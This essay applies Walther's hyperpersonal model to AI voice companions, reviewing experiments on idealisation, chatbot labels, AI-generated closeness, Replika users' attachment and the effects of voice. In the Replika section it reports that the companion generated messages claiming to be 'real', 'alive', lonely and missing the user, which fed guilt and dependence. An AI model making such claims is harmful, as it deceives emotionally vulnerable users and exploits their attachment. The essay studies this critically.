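# The Hyperpersonal Model and Idealised Attachment to Voice-Based AI Companions

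## What the hyperpersonal model claims and how a voice companion works

The hyperpersonal model is a theory in communication research, proposed by the American scholar Joseph Walther in 1996. It tries to explain why people who know each other only through a screen sometimes come to like each other more than they would in person. Mediated communication is "hyperpersonal" when it produces more liking or intimacy than comparable face-to-face contact. Walther had in mind computer-mediated communication between people, which in the mid-1990s meant typing in email, discussion boards and early chat systems.

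A voice companion is an AI system that talks aloud with users and serves, by design or in practice, as a friend or partner. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use the companion app Replika and the general assistant ChatGPT, describes users who grew deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. The title comes close to a lay definition of "hyperpersonal". Walther's theory is about people typing to people, however, and may not explain why some users find a talking machine better than a person. It relies on the correspondents being unable to see or hear each other and on each wanting to make a good impression. A talking machine restores some of the missing cues, which are signals such as a word, a pause, a tone or a face from which one party infers something about the other, and it is far from clear whether the machine wants anything.

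Three more terms need defining because people often confuse them. Idealisation means forming a more favourable impression of a partner than the available cues support. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person seeks the partner for comfort and feels distress at its loss. Emotional dependence means relying on a partner for emotional support to a degree that the user finds hard to give up. Someone can idealise a companion within ten minutes, long before any attachment forms, and can stay attached to one whose faults they know well. Walther's theory concerns impressions, liking and intimacy, so even if it were entirely correct, we would still need to explain how these lead to attachment or dependence.

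### From impersonal to hyperpersonal

Early researchers expected communication by computer to be cold. Short, Williams and Christie had argued in 1976, from work on teleconferencing, that people feel less warmth and involvement when a medium carries fewer kinds of cue. A decade later, Siegel and colleagues added that people who type to each other lose sight of individuality and social norms, and become self-absorbed, stubborn and hostile. Daft and Lengel ranked media by "richness", with face-to-face talk at the top. Walther's *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, a handbook chapter that reviews thirteen theories, groups these ideas under "cues-filtered-out", a label Culnan and Markus coined in 1987. The ideas share the premise that the medium removes nonverbal cues and that nothing else fulfils their social functions. By that reasoning, people should feel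 more affection for a companion that speaks than for one that types, and more still for a person in the room.

People made friends on the early internet, contrary to the prediction. Walther attributed part of the mismatch to the many experiments that gave strangers only one short session, which is long enough to form an impression in person but too short to form one by typing. His 1992 social information processing theory assumes that people want to form impressions of each other and get on, whatever the medium. The theory holds that when people can't see or hear each other, they convey the same social information through word choice, style and the timing of messages. Text carries less of this information per exchange, so relationships take longer to develop but can still reach the same point.

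Walther, Loh and Granka demonstrated the mechanism in a 2005 experiment. Pairs discussed a controversial issue, either in person or by live computer chat, and the researchers privately told one member of each pair to become more or less friendly, however they chose. In person, vocal cues did most to shift the partner's impression, followed by body movement, and the words themselves had no significant influence. In chat, the words shifted the impression, and they explained at least as much of the variation in the partners' ratings as the nonverbal cues had in person.

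Walther went further in his 1996 article. He accepted that mediated communication can be impersonal, and thought this an advantage in some settings, such as when a group has a decision to make. He also proposed that mediated communication can sometimes surpass ordinary interpersonal contact under favourable conditions, and he needed to explain what those conditions were.

### The four processes

Walther built that account from the elements of communication: a receiver, a sender, a channel and feedback. In the handbook chapter, he describes a process for each.

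Receivers fill in what an unseen partner's messages leave out, and they idealise the partner if the first clues are favourable. Walther originally tied this to group identity, arguing that receivers overestimate how much an unseen partner resembles them when the two seem to belong to the same group. He later allowed for other triggers, such as a personality stereotype or a faint resemblance to somebody the receiver already knows.

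Senders, meanwhile, practise selective self-presentation, choosing which facts and cues about themselves to disclose in order to be liked. A typed message does not reveal an awkward interruption or a badly timed glance. Much of this selection is indirect, showing more in what writers agree with, and how warmly, than in outright boasts.

The channel makes this easier. Writers can pause, edit and rewrite before anyone sees the result, and they can give the wording the attention that, in person, they would give to watching the other person and minding their own behaviour. Asynchronous systems, in which messages are written at one time and read later, give them the most opportunity to do this. Walther also expected such systems to encourage more sociable talk than live ones, but gamers and chat users turned out to be very sociable in real time, and he concedes that the status of this part of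 the argument is unclear.

Feedback connects the model's other components. A reader who has idealised a writer replies in a way that reflects that impression, the writer then acts to match it, and each exchange strengthens the effect. Walther borrowed this mechanism from social psychology's concept of behavioural confirmation, in which one person's expectation changes how they treat a partner, who then behaves as expected.

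Walther lists two things as under-researched, the reciprocal effects of feedback and whether the model's four parts hold together as a whole, though he notes some progress on both. Receivers might well idealise, and senders present themselves selectively, without any feedback loop forming between them. Even good evidence for one part therefore does little to support the loop, which is what would turn a pleasant first impression into something more intense.

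### How well the model has held up between people

Research on human communication supports the model, but in fewer settings than its reputation suggests. Scott and Fullwood (2020), in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, concluded that the evidence largely favours it, especially where people communicate by text alone. One of the better results they cite is from an online dating experiment by Antheunis, Schouten and Walther. Pairs who first got acquainted by text reported more social attraction when they then met in person than pairs who first met by video call.

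The same review collects contrary findings in four areas. Even with time to edit, people often write messages that make a poor impression: text-speak makes a writer seem less intelligent and less conscientious, and language errors on dating sites make people less romantically appealing. The model relied on the absence of cues that photographs and video restore. Social media pages also show what other people post about someone, and observers trust those posts more than the person's own claims.

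Of the four areas, self-disclosure is the hardest to reconcile with the model. Walther expected people to reveal more of themselves online, but one meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) found no difference between online and face-to-face contact. Another found more disclosure in person than online, and more by video than by text, although many of the people studied already knew each other before they talked online and used several media at once.

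An experiment by Sprecher, also in the review, included audio. Pairs of participants talked twice, first by text, audio, video or face to face, and then all by video. The text pairs liked each other less than the other pairs did after the first conversation, but had caught up after the second. This seems to fit Walther's 1992 theory, in which text is slow, better than his 1996 theory, in which text can work better than richer channels. But the experiment can't settle which theory is right, because the text pairs gained a richer channel and more time together.

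The review is also limited as evidence about companions. The four tenets that Scott and Fullwood examine (control over one's image, asynchronous timing, physical distance and spare attention) all concern the sender and the channel. They do not include idealisation by the receiver or the feedback loop, so a favourable verdict on them is little evidence for the half of the model that a user's feelings for a companion would depend on most.

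Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, review twenty-five years of the model and restate its original scope: people using text-based systems had to substitute language for nonverbal cues, and the effects followed from that substitution. They identify settings that still meet those conditions and explore how the model's principles extend to social media that mix text, pictures and video. Their examples are deceptive online romances, including present-day romance scams. Such a scam is probably the nearest human precedent for a companion, since the affection on one side is manufactured, although the scammer is a person who reads the victim's messages and has their own reasons for replying.

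Walther himself does not appear to have applied the model to AI companions, so the extension is other people's work and not a statement of his own position. Walther's *Vita* (2024) includes a 2023 paper with Lew on how people evaluate conversations with humans and with AI chatbots, and two studies of AI doctors, but its entries from the preceding dozen years contain nothing on AI companions. The Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Joe Walther*, gives online hate as the subject of his current research. The doctor studies, which come closest to the topic, examine what happens when a system brings up personal details about a patient. According to the centre's summary, AI doctors worked best when they drew on patients' social information and gave them control over privacy.

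### What counts as a voice companion in late 2026

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, defines a companion chatbot as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship, in contrast to an assistant that completes a task. This definition describes the products better than how people use them, since a general assistant becomes a voice companion when someone talks to it every evening as a friend. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that public debate wrongly assumes emotional support from AI begins with a lonely person deliberately seeking out a dedicated app. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, likewise treat companions and assistants as overlapping in use.

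Character.AI is the best known of the dedicated products. Its users create their own characters, hold voice calls with them and pin memories for them to keep, according to a software directory's page, *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that it had agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney, and the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) adds that the court approved rules for bidding on 4 November. The company still had about 12 million users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Reuters figures cited in DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？*, a Chinese article on the companion market.

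The same article describes a difficult year for AI companions in China. In July, the game company miHoYo launched Olivia Lin, a virtual piano student, and ended its online service after 29 days. Another firm's 3D companion, EVE, opened in April and ran short of computing power by its second day. Closures matter for attachment because users can lose a companion for reasons unrelated to the relationship.

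Larger firms whose main business is something else have also entered the market. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes the companions in xAI's Grok app, including a character designed for flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play. It also describes stuffed toys that the company Curio sells for children as young as three, which use a language model to talk. The paper cites an estimate by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media use, that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. ChatGPT, which has a voice mode, is also a voice companion for anyone who uses it for company.

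### From microphone to reply

Voice companions come in two main versions. In the modular version, a speech recogniser turns the user's audio into text. Software then assembles a prompt, one long text containing a description of the persona, some stored notes about the user, the recent conversation and the user's latest words. The persona is the character the companion presents, including its name, voice, manner and stated history. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, generates a reply to the prompt a fragment at a time. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into speech in the persona's voice, often starting before the language model has finished.

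The transcript keeps the user's words but loses most of the other information in their speech, so the language model receives the same text whether the user says "I'm fine" in a cracking voice or with a laugh. A simple system can also misjudge when the user has finished speaking, because it treats a long enough silence as the end of their turn. If the user stops to think, the companion may start talking.

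A speech-to-speech model uses one network to turn the user's speech into a spoken reply. It converts sound into a sequence of small numerical units, much as a language model breaks text into pieces of words. It then generates units of the same kind, which a decoder turns back into sound. Because the conversation doesn't have to pass through a transcript, the user's tone can influence the reply, and the reply can include a hesitation or a laugh.

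Some recent voice systems are also full-duplex, meaning that they process incoming speech while producing their own. OpenAI brought one to ChatGPT in July 2026 under the name GPT-Live. *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) credits it with ending the "walkie-talkie" delays of earlier versions. According to *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (Bonifacic, 2026), GPT-Live acknowledges users while they are still speaking and slows down on request. Typed text lacks cues such as the "mm-hm" a listener uses to encourage a speaker to go on. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling out further improvements by September.

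Both versions need separate software to carry information from one conversation to the next, because the network's parameters normally stay fixed while people talk to it, and nothing a user confides changes the language model. The software saves notes from past conversations (a sister's name, a job interview on Thursday) and copies the ones that seem relevant into the prompt. If the software picks the wrong note, or none, the companion will appear to have forgotten. If the company swaps in a new language model, the companion's manner can change even if the notes and the persona description stay the same.

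The persona description may come from the company, another user or the person who will be talking to the companion. The correspondents Walther studied had to imagine the traits they could not observe, but a companion's user can often specify them in advance. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), being able to choose a companion's avatar, gender and personality lets users project the qualities of an ideal partner onto it and speeds up emotional attachment.

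## The listener: does the user idealise the machine?

People who type to a stranger soon form an opinion of them, often on little evidence. Walther cites interviews in which online daters judged people's character from their spelling mistakes or the hour at which they asked for a date. According to the receiver part of the hyperpersonal model, people use these first clues to fill the gaps in what they know, so they idealise the other person when the clues are favourable.

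Walther originally proposed that readers fill in their impression of a partner from group identity. He took this idea from the SIDE model of Lea and Spears, in which the attraction is to the group rather than the individual. On this account, a football supporter who warms to an unseen fellow supporter would warm to any other. Walther later added stereotypes and chance resemblances, which lead to an impression of an individual, and this is closer to what people report about companions. A companion's persona supplies a name, a manner and a history to stereotype, and a user who writes the persona can make it resemble anyone they like.

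People who read a partner's messages don't always fill in missing information about that partner favourably. *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which people who met by text formed more extreme impressions of each other's personalities than people who met in person, and exaggerated how far a partner had dominated the conversation. Extreme impressions can be negative, so evidence that users feel strongly about a companion is not enough to show that they idealise it.

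### Why a confidence feels more intimate online

In 2011 the same three researchers published an experiment showing one way readers come to feel close to someone they can't see. They recruited 85 students at an American university and paired each with a woman who was secretly working for the researchers. The two took turns coming up with ten survival tips for new students, either in a meeting room or by instant messenger from separate rooms. The woman always gave the same tips, but she backed up two of them with details about herself that were intimate in one version and not in the other.

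Students who received these confidences by chat felt more intimacy than students who heard them in person. The researchers also asked the students why they thought she had opened up. The possible explanations were her personality, the effect of the medium, and her relationship with the student. According to Walther's account of the results, the chat students cited the relationship more often than the face-to-face students did. This difference statistically accounted for all of the extra intimacy.

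The 2013 paper analyses what the students said in the same sessions. As Jiang and colleagues predicted, the chat students rated the woman's disclosures as more intimate and answered with more intimate disclosures of their own. A later paper, *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* (2017), supported the idea that disclosure leads to liking because readers take a confidence as a sign of the relationship. It did not find that this explanation led readers to disclose more in return, so that part of the mechanism has less support.

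This makes the receiver process more concrete. Receivers can fill a gap by inventing a trait, but also by supplying a motive. The students in chat supplied a flattering one, assuming that the other person had told them something because of the relationship between them.

The user of an AI companion can explain its disclosures another way, which is that a company designed it to say such things to everyone. Users who keep this in mind should feel less intimacy from the same disclosure, while those who forget it or never accepted it should react much as the students did.

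### More favourable than what?

Saying that someone idealises a partner means comparing their impression of the partner with some standard. The hyperpersonal model involves two different comparisons, which are not always kept separate.

Walther's model compares impressions formed online with those formed through the same sort of contact face to face. He defines hyperpersonal impressions as those that exceed what occurs in "parallel off-line interactions", and the 2011 experiment tested this by having the same women disclose the same things in a room. In everyday use, "idealise" implies a different comparison, with the truth about the partner. Walther discusses this as warranting, the support that a claim about a person gets from evidence the person can't manipulate. One study he cites found that most online daters misstated their age, weight or height. Anyone who believed such a profile had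 too high an opinion of its owner, whatever they might have felt on meeting in person.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a shy man is much funnier by text than in a bar, and friends who have known him for twenty years think his texts are the better guide to what he is like. A woman who meets him online will like him more than she would have in the bar, so her impression is hyperpersonal, but it isn't wrong.

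An AI companion has no face-to-face counterpart. A company could put the persona into a robot or give it a face on a screen, but that would be another version of the product, not an original that the text or voice had stood in for. There is therefore no answer to whether people like the companion more than they would in person. People do compare companions with humans they know, but that compares two partners, whereas Walther compares two ways of meeting the same partner.

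We can still compare a user's beliefs with the truth if we separate the persona from the system that produces it. The persona is a fictional character. If its description makes it patient and fond of jazz, a user who believes it has these traits is right, just as a reader is right that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin. But users can be wrong about the real system. They may think that the companion misses them between conversations, that the language model is learning from each conversation as it happens, or that the companion will always be there. Such beliefs are flattering and can be false, so they count as idealisation in the ordinary sense. Belief that the companion is sentient is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for sentience in a machine.

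Experimenters have mostly avoided all this by using a different comparison. They show two groups the same words, telling one group that a person wrote them and the other that a machine did. Because only the label differs, any difference in the ratings must come from the listeners. The method measures how much of an impression depends on something other than the messages, which is what the receiver process is about. It can't show which group's impression is more accurate, or that an effect is hyperpersonal in Walther's sense.

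### What the word "chatbot" costs

Walther has used this method himself. In *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, Lew and Walther (2022) first asked 97 Americans what they would expect from a salesperson and from a chatbot on a shopping website. They expected the chatbot to reply faster, but also to stick more closely to a script and treat them less as individuals. A reader might use stereotypes like these, which are socially unflattering, to fill gaps.

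In the main experiment, 258 people watched a simulated chat on a shoe shop's website. A customer was trying to find shoes in size 10E, and a representative named Ro could offer little help. Some viewers read that Ro was an employee and others that Ro was a chatbot. The experiment also varied how fast Ro replied (after 8 seconds or 40) and how closely the replies built on what the customer had said. Within each version, the wording was identical whether Ro was described as an employee or a chatbot.

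The label affected only ratings of social attraction, measured on a seven-point scale with items such as whether Ro could be a friend. The supposed human averaged 4.06 and the supposed chatbot 3.30. Ratings of competence, trustworthiness and ability to get the job done did not differ reliably. Neither did ratings of goodwill, which included whether Ro "cares about me" (4.27 for the supposed human and 4.21 for the supposed chatbot). Viewers apparently thought the chatbot about as well-meaning as the employee but were less inclined to see it as a friend. Lew and Walther suggest that people rated it lower because it was a chatbot, not because of anything it did.

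Ro's behaviour also mattered. The version that replied quickly and took up the customer's points scored 4.48 for social attraction, while the other three versions scored between 3.19 and 3.56. This held for both "employees" and "chatbots". Responsiveness therefore mattered at least as much as being human, and companion companies can engineer it.

The experiment did not closely resemble companionship. The viewers watched somebody else's conversation, which was about shoes and ended without a sale. The researchers also excluded 115 people who couldn't correctly recall whether Ro was a human or a chatbot. This is reasonable, since a label can hardly affect people who didn't take it in, but the result therefore describes people who had the label firmly in mind. Someone in the middle of a long conversation with a companion may not be thinking about the label.

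### Fifteen minutes with a new friend

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), studied something closer to a real relationship. In their two studies, 492 students in Germany, aged 18 to 35, each spent about 15 minutes getting to know a stranger of the same gender by text. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Some pairs got eight small-talk questions, while others got eight "deep-talk" questions about things like their most treasured memory or what they value most in a friendship.

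The researchers had collected all of the stranger's answers in advance. Half came from six students who had answered the same questions in a laboratory. The rest came from PaLM 2, a Google language model that the researchers had prompted in a single sentence to invent six typical students and answer for them. A 50-second wait in a virtual waiting room and random pauses between answers made the exchange seem live.

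This artificiality is useful for studying the receiver process. The partner's messages were fixed and couldn't respond to anything the participant wrote, so no feedback loop could form, and any closeness had to come from how participants interpreted the messages. Participants reported how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from slightly to heavily overlapping.

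In the first study, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the language model's answers felt closer to their partner (4.48 on average) than those who had read a real student's (3.85). After small talk, those who had read a real student's answers felt closer (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had predicted the opposite, with humans doing better overall and having their largest lead in deep talk.

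Kleinert and colleagues attribute the result to greater self-disclosure in the language model's answers. A word-counting program found more language about the self, emotions and other people in its deep-talk answers than in the students', and participants felt closer to partners whose answers contained more of it. The link was fairly weak, explaining about 6% of the variation in closeness. Participants also revealed slightly more about themselves to the language model's characters, but this was not reliably related to how close they felt. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back on emotional subjects because a listener might react badly or misuse the information, a risk that doesn't apply to a language model.

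The first study shows that a language model can be a very effective sender, but it provides little evidence about whether listeners idealise machines. Both groups thought they were writing to an unseen student, so they had the same gaps to fill, and the difference between the groups came from the answers they received.

The second study took the 164 deep-talk participants from the first study and added 170 who believed they were dealing with an AI. Half of the new participants read the language model's answers, and the other half read a real student's. Participants who thought their partner was human reported an average closeness of 4.17, compared with 3.72 for those who thought it was an AI. Since the two groups read the same answers, the difference must come from the readers' beliefs. Closeness still rose over the conversation in both groups, by about one point among those who thought they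 were talking to an AI and about 1.2 points among the others.

Participants who believed that their partner was an AI also wrote less, about 182 words versus 198, and people who wrote less felt less close to their partner. The researchers infer that the label reduces people's motivation to engage. They may be right, but the study can't rule out that feeling less close leads people to write less.

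The full title adds that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is stronger than the results allow. If the AI's advantage depended on the label, the gap between AI and human answers should have differed between the two labels. The researchers found no reliable difference (p = .155, where the usual threshold is .05). Across both labels combined, the AI's answers were still slightly ahead, by 4.11 to 3.77, though chance could account for this too. The study shows that the AI label lowers closeness whoever wrote the answers, but not that the AI's advantage vanishes once people know they are dealing with an AI.

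Kleinert and colleagues cite other evidence that the label matters. In work by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people preferred an AI's response to an emotional situation over a human's until they realised it came from an AI. The language model in the 2026 paper is also very old, since the researchers collected its answers in February 2024. A current one would probably write more engaging answers. But the label effect comes from what people believe about the writer, and better writing wouldn't necessarily change that.

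### Users who know and love it anyway

The heavy users described in *She's Like a Person but Better* mostly find an AI companion a better substitute for a person than these experiments alone would suggest. The title comes from a 42-year-old man who said he was much more comfortable talking to his Replika than to "most breathing people". The researchers surveyed 204 people who had used Replika or ChatGPT for at least three hours a week, and interviewed 30 of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, Replika users rated their love for the chatbot 6.62 on average, and ChatGPT users 2.44.

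"Bounded personhood" is the study's term for this mixture of deep attachment and denial that the chatbot is really like a person. One man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but said he wasn't ready to believe she truly had thoughts and emotions. Many interviewees said the conversations felt real while they were happening and that the doubts came when they stopped to think.

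About half of the 15 Replika users interviewed believed that their companion had genuine humanlike qualities. In the survey, 27.2% of Replika users thought that AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. For these people, the label "AI" may not be a reason to hold back, since they don't take it to mean that nobody is there.

Calling an AI companion "better than a person" may not be an idealisation, since much of the praise in the interviews seems accurate. Users valued a companion that was always available, didn't judge them and never lost patience. A divorced man of 43 liked that his Replika was a "blank slate" with no emotional baggage, and had given up looking for human dates. That decision may be worrying, but he understands what the product offers and prefers it.

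Other remarks look more like idealisation. The same man thought that AI partners were honest, which is a generous view of systems that generate claims about their own feelings to suit a persona. A woman whose disability kept her largely at home valued her Replika's stability and said that it probably wouldn't reject or leave her. This was optimistic, because companion companies close and change their products, but she seems to have had some sense of the risk, since she regularly backed up their chats.

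Other Replika users went further and felt that the companion depended on them. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Replika forum on Reddit. They describe users who took on the companion's point of view and tried to meet its needs. One felt guilty about neglecting their Replika and pictured her sitting by the phone. Another wrote in the same post that "she's not real" and that they really loved each other. Some who considered deleting the app worried that doing so would cause a death.

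At least part of the explanation for these cases is what the sender told the users. Replika generated messages in which it described itself as "real" and "alive", and others saying that it was lonely and had missed the user. Luka, Replika's developer, advertised that it "genuinely cares about you". A user who came to believe in Replika's feelings was believing what the sender had said, and had no mutual friend to check with. Idealisation, as defined at the start, goes beyond the available cues, but here the cues included explicit claims that Replika had feelings.

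The same posts contain a purer case of gap-filling. After a software update changed how Replika behaved, one user who hadn't heard about the update concluded that "even their Replika" hated them, and was relieved to learn the real reason on the forum. This is the mechanism from the 2011 experiment, applied to software. The user attributed a change in the messages to the relationship rather than to a technical cause. Gap-filling can also be unfavourable, as it was here.

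Strong attachment didn't require a high opinion of the companion either. Some users called their Replika clingy or toxic, or compared it to an abusive partner, and Laestadius and colleagues found that people often carried on despite the distress. They searched for posts that mentioned mental health, so their sample can't show how common this was. But it does show that users can stay attached without idealising the companion, so depth of attachment is a poor measure of idealisation.

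### Does the label stop idealisation, or wear off?

Two obvious explanations could reconcile the experiments with the committed users. One is that the label blocks gap-filling: people who know they are dealing with a machine don't imagine a warm personality behind the messages, and the enthusiasts are exceptions. The other is that the label matters at first but loses its effect with long use, as hundreds of hours of agreeable conversation make people less conscious that they are talking to an AI.

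The AI label reduces closeness, but "blocks" is too strong a word. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, the label lowered closeness by 0.45 points on a scale where individual answers typically varied by almost two points either side of the average. Plenty of people who thought they were talking to an AI must therefore have felt closer to it than the average participant felt to a supposed human. Closeness also grew under both labels. Lew and Walther found a larger reduction, but they asked onlookers whether they would like to be friends with a shoe shop's chatbot.

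The case for long use has a different weakness, which is that neither study of committed users measured the same people before and after. Both found their participants among those who had stayed, and people who try a companion and feel nothing don't spend three hours a week with it or post about it on Reddit. Even if time changed nobody's mind, a survey of heavy users would still find unusually attached ones. *She's Like a Person but Better* gives some reason to suspect this. Its Replika users scored higher than its ChatGPT users on a general tendency to see human qualities in technology, and they may well have brought that tendency with them. (Studies that follow new users over several weeks are better placed to separate the two, and they belong with the evidence on feedback.)

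A third possibility, which fits the findings better than the other two, is that the label is another first clue that readers use to fill gaps, as they do with a name or a spelling mistake. Lew and Walther cite Sundar's idea of a "machine heuristic", a set of stereotypes that people draw on when they deal with computers. Some are unfavourable, such as that machines are cold and unemotional. Others are favourable, such as that machines are objective and don't gossip. Someone looking for a new friend will mostly think of the unfavourable stereotypes, but someone who has been hurt by people, or is exhausted by keeping up appearances, may think of the favourable ones. The divorced man who felt that AI partners had "no social masks" seems to have been attracted to his companion partly because he knew it was a machine.

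If this is right, the receiver process operates under either label, but the label changes what people fill the gaps with, and the result depends on what they want from the partner. That would explain why Lew and Walther's viewers rated the chatbot lower as a friend but not as an adviser, and how a user can love a companion while insisting that it isn't a person. It would also explain the modest average effect in the German study if the label put some participants off and reassured others, but this is speculative because the researchers didn't ask participants what the label made them think of. They did find that people with a strong concern for the welfare of others and of nature felt closer to partners they thought were human, but they found no such pattern for partners they thought were AI. This at least suggests that the label doesn't affect everyone equally.

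The rival theory is that people treat computers as social actors out of habit and without much thought. It would also predict that users feel warmth towards a machine they know to be a machine, but it explains less well why some people prefer the machine because it is not human.

A better test of idealisation would check users' beliefs about the companion against how the product works. Researchers could ask new users, on the first day and again some months later, how much the companion remembers about them, whether it does anything between their conversations, and whether it would say the same affectionate things to someone else. Most of these studies collected scores for closeness and love, which can't distinguish a user who has a false picture of the companion from one who understands it accurately and likes it.

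## The channel: what changes when the companion speaks

Most of the experiments described so far used text. If the hyperpersonal model is right, a companion that talks should be harder to idealise than one that types.

The channel part of the model relies on missing cues, time to compose and the chance to edit. *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions* (Walther, DeAndrea and Tong, 2010) describes the benefit as control over how the sender comes across.

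Live speech between people weakens all three. A phone call carries pitch, pace, volume and breath, which most speakers control only partly. Someone who goes quiet for ten seconds to find a better phrase shows the listener that the question was awkward. They can correct a clumsy sentence, but only after the listener has heard it.

Voice and text differ in degree, though. Oviedo and Fox Tree (2021) place phone calls between text and face-to-face talk in the number of cues they carry. A caller still can't see the other person's face, clothes or home, and so can imagine them. Typing can also reveal things the writer didn't intend. UT Austin's *Different Virtual Communication Methods Convey Different Meanings* describes research in which typos made the writer's emotion seem much more intense in angry or joyful emails, while readers of neutral emails put the typos down to a lack of intelligence.

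According to the older "cues-filtered-out" theories, people should feel warmer towards a partner they can hear. This doesn't directly contradict the prediction that voice makes idealisation harder, because a user could feel warmer towards a companion and still have a less inflated impression of it.

### Seeming clever by text and by voice

Epley and Kruger (2004), in *When what you type isn't what they read*, studied whether people give up a false first impression of someone once they communicate with that person. According to Walther and colleagues, interviewers received a fake profile that made a male student look either bright or dim, then asked him six set questions. Half heard his answers over an audio link, and half read answers on a screen.

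The fake profile did not reliably change how intelligent listeners thought the man was, but it did affect readers. Men with the "dim" profile came across as much less intelligent in text than by voice. Epley and Kruger argued that text has too few cues for readers to notice that their first impression is wrong.

This only partly fits the hyperpersonal model. Readers who build an impression on their first clue are behaving as the model's receiver process predicts. But in the model, senders can also use text to look better than they would in speech, and these men looked worse in text.

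Walther and colleagues objected that the men in the main text conditions hadn't typed anything. An assistant had transcribed what they said aloud in the voice condition and sent that to the readers. This kept the words identical, which is normally good practice, but it gave nobody the chance to compose for a reader, which the channel process depends on. The interviewers also had to stick to their questions, with no follow-ups or small talk. Epley and Kruger ran one experiment in which people typed their own answers, and it gave similar results, so transcription can't be the whole explanation. However, that experiment still banned other conversation.

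For their replication, Walther and colleagues had 19 men each answer the questions twice, once over a microphone and once in a live chat room, with a different interviewer each time. The questions included which American president they would like to meet and what they would ask of a genie. The 38 interviewers were students and could say what they liked. Half saw a profile of a smartly dressed Asian-American man who was studying physics and philosophy and had excellent grades. The rest saw a profile of a white man in a Metallica T-shirt who was studying hospitality management and had poor grades. Afterwards, each interviewer rated the man's intelligence on a seven-point scale.

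| Average intelligence rating | Chat | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| After the "bright" profile | 5.50 | 4.88 |
| After the "dim" profile | 4.67 | 4.52 |

Men with the bright profile did best in chat, and men with the dim profile did about as well in chat as by voice. Walther and colleagues concluded that text had let people make a better impression, especially when they already had a bright profile. A companion nearly always has this advantage, because its persona amounts to a flattering profile that the user reads or writes before the first conversation.

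The evidence is weak, however. Each of the four averages comes from only 8 to 11 interviewers. The statistical test that supported the hyperpersonal prediction (p = .027, one-tailed) effectively compared the highest average with the lowest, which differ in both profile and medium. Of the 0.98-point gap, about 0.6 comes from the profile and only about 0.4 from the medium. The published averages and spreads imply a t-statistic of about 1.1 for the medium alone, below the usual threshold of about 2, so chance could easily have produced the advantage for chat.

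The replication also reproduced part of Epley and Kruger's finding, that the profile made a reliable difference in chat but not by voice. In the original experiments, this was because text lowered impressions of the men with the dim profile, whereas in the replication it was because text raised impressions of the men with the bright one.

In transcripts from this experiment and a second one, interviewees averaged 6.11 false starts and filled pauses (such as "um") when speaking, compared with 1.60 of these or their typed equivalents in chat. They also gave more answers and reasons in chat, averaging 16.66 against 13.60 in speech. In the intelligence experiment, the more a man wrote in chat, the further his interviewer's opinion moved from the fake profile, but the amount he said aloud had no such relationship. Walther and colleagues think listeners were relying on the men's voices instead.

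Their second experiment found no effect of medium. Sixteen women gave interviews by voice and by chat, and the interviewers, who had seen a misleading photograph, rated how extraverted they were. The average ratings were 4.82 in chat and 4.71 by voice after one photograph, and 3.98 in chat and 4.08 by voice after the other. The women seemed more outgoing in whichever medium they used second, which suggests that practice mattered more than the channel. This order effect also left the researchers unable to test their hypothesis properly.

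Both experiments used live chat, so the people typing had little time to polish their answers. Email might have given them a larger advantage, but it would be a poor comparison for a companion, which usually replies within seconds.

In the speed-dating experiment by Antheunis, Schouten and Walther (2020), 39 people formed 95 pairings, and text pairs felt more social attraction than video pairs. This advantage lasted when the pairs met in person, but romantic attraction fell, which roughly fits the idea that text had encouraged romantic hopes that the real person then disappointed. But video adds a face as well as a voice, so the experiment can't show the effect of voice alone. Sprecher's experiment did have an audio condition, and its text pairs liked each other less after the first conversation than the other pairs did.

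The case that voice reduces idealisation between people is plausible but weak. Speech exposes more hesitation, but whether this makes the speaker less appealing seems to depend on what the listener expected and what they are judging.

### Who controls the voice?

A voice can shake, trail off or speed up involuntarily, so two people talking on the phone both lose some control over their cues. When a person talks to a companion, only the person loses that control, because the companion's pauses, breaths and laughs are all generated, like its words.

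The interviewees who said "um" were searching for words while somebody waited. A speech synthesiser doesn't get nervous or tired. If a companion says "um", either its developers wanted it to or the network picked it up from recordings of people, so the sound doesn't indicate what it would in a person.

The prediction that voice should reduce idealisation assumes that speech adds unflattering cues, which the speaker would have edited out of a message. AI companions undermine this prediction because a company can choose a voice that sounds warm, unhurried and pleased to hear from the user, and can keep it that way in every conversation. Adding that voice to a text companion adds mostly favourable cues, so users could easily come to like the companion more.

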